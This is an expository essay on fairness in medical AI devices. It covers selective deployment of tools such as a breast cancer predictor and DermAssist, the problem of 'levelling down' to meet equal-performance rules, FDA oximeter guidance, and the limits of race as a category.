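*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends restricted use. Its clearest example is a tool from the University of Cambridge that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The tool's developers used data from almost a million women and left men out. About one man has breast cancer for every 100 women, so waiting for enough data on men would have denied women a good tool for years. Including men too early could have led to bad advice about their treatment.

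Their harder case is DermAssist, a Google app that helps people identify skin conditions. Only 46 of the 16,530 images in the published training data for the underlying model showed the darkest skin type, as did one of the 4,146 in the validation data. Google said it gathered more data before launch, and Vandersluis and Savulescu do not claim to know how well the app works on dark skin. They argue that if it still does dark-skinned users more good than harm, Google should offer it to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group. If it does them more harm than good, they see a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned users while the company urgently collects more data.

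A device's performance for a group should therefore be compared with the care that group would get without it. Suppose the cancer device detected 85% of cases in the 500 patients instead of 40%. That would be well below the 96% for everyone else, but better than the 80% that doctors detect alone. Restricting the device would mean 25 fewer detections a year among those patients. Roller and colleagues similarly argue that a biased model with clear warnings can still be useful, especially where doctors have no other decision support. They add that disclosing a model's bias must not become an excuse for leaving it uncorrected.

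Past injustice complicates the calculation. Vandersluis and Savulescu follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to worse-off people should count for more, within limits. In the original example, if a regulator gave each cancer among the 500 at least 1.35 times the weight of one among the 4,500, releasing the device to everyone would no longer be a net gain. Restricted use would still be a net gain, because it leaves the 500 no worse off than before.

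The more practical objection is that companies might build only a "majority" version and never finish the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept this risk. They want regulators to check that the company has a good scientific reason for leaving a group out and that it carries out its plan to include the group on time. They also acknowledge that restriction works only if staff or software can reliably recognise the patients to exclude, and they favour delay if this isn't possible.

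### Equality by making the best results worse

Developers can satisfy a rule that requires equal results by harming the group that does best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and illustrate it with an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The developers can first reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also produces more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some borderline white patients as low risk, which makes the tool miss more cancers without helping anyone.

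This can happen without anyone intending it. Many fairness methods search for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing the predictions for uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, so these methods raise those predictions in one group and lower them in the other.

Suppose the cancer device detects 96% of cancers in the 4,500 patients and 85% in the 500, and that both groups do better than they would with doctors alone. If a regulator allowed a gap of no more than 5 percentage points, the company could comply by raising the threshold for the larger group until the device detected only 90% of their cancers. It would then miss 270 more cancers a year, with no benefit to the smaller group.

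Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum acceptable rate for every group. The company could then pass only by improving the weak result and would have no reason to worsen the strong one. The minimum has to cover specificity as well as sensitivity, because software that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100% in every group.

The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters limits the gap in accuracy between groups. A company could narrow that gap by making readings worse for people with light skin, but the draft also requires good overall accuracy, which limits how much worse they could get. The company would also have little reason to do this, since an oximeter that could adjust its readings for light skin could presumably correct them for dark skin instead.

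The levelling-down objection applies to rules about what a device must achieve, and has much less force against publishing results. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gaps between groups a helpful warning when used for finding problems in a model. Problems arise when closing the gap becomes a target. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends reporting the average and the result for every group, including advantaged ones, instead of only the gap or the worst result. A buyer could then see whether a company had narrowed a gap by improving results for one group or by worsening them for another.

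### Is race too crude a category?

Race is a poor guide to biology, and people of the same recorded race may differ greatly in skin tone, ancestry and access to care. *Generalization*, a 2024 article on AI in patient care, warns that withholding a tool because of a social category rather than a biological cause could repeat past discrimination. A hospital that excluded all Black patients from a skin app that works poorly on dark skin would deny it to some people with fairly light skin and still use it on dark-skinned patients of other races.

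When the cause of a performance gap is known, companies can measure it directly. In its draft guidance on oximeters, the FDA proposes grouping volunteers by skin tone and warns that the skin-tone scale is not a stand-in for race or ethnicity. For a program that reads X-rays, body position or the type of machine may explain a gap better than race does.

Researchers often find a gap before they understand it. The Michigan team exposed the oximeter problem by comparing Black and white patients, because hospital records included race but not skin tone. If the hospitals had stopped recording race because it was crude, the false readings would have been harder to find. Race is therefore worth including in a table of results, because a gap can prompt researchers to look for the cause, but it is a bad basis for deciding who may use a device.
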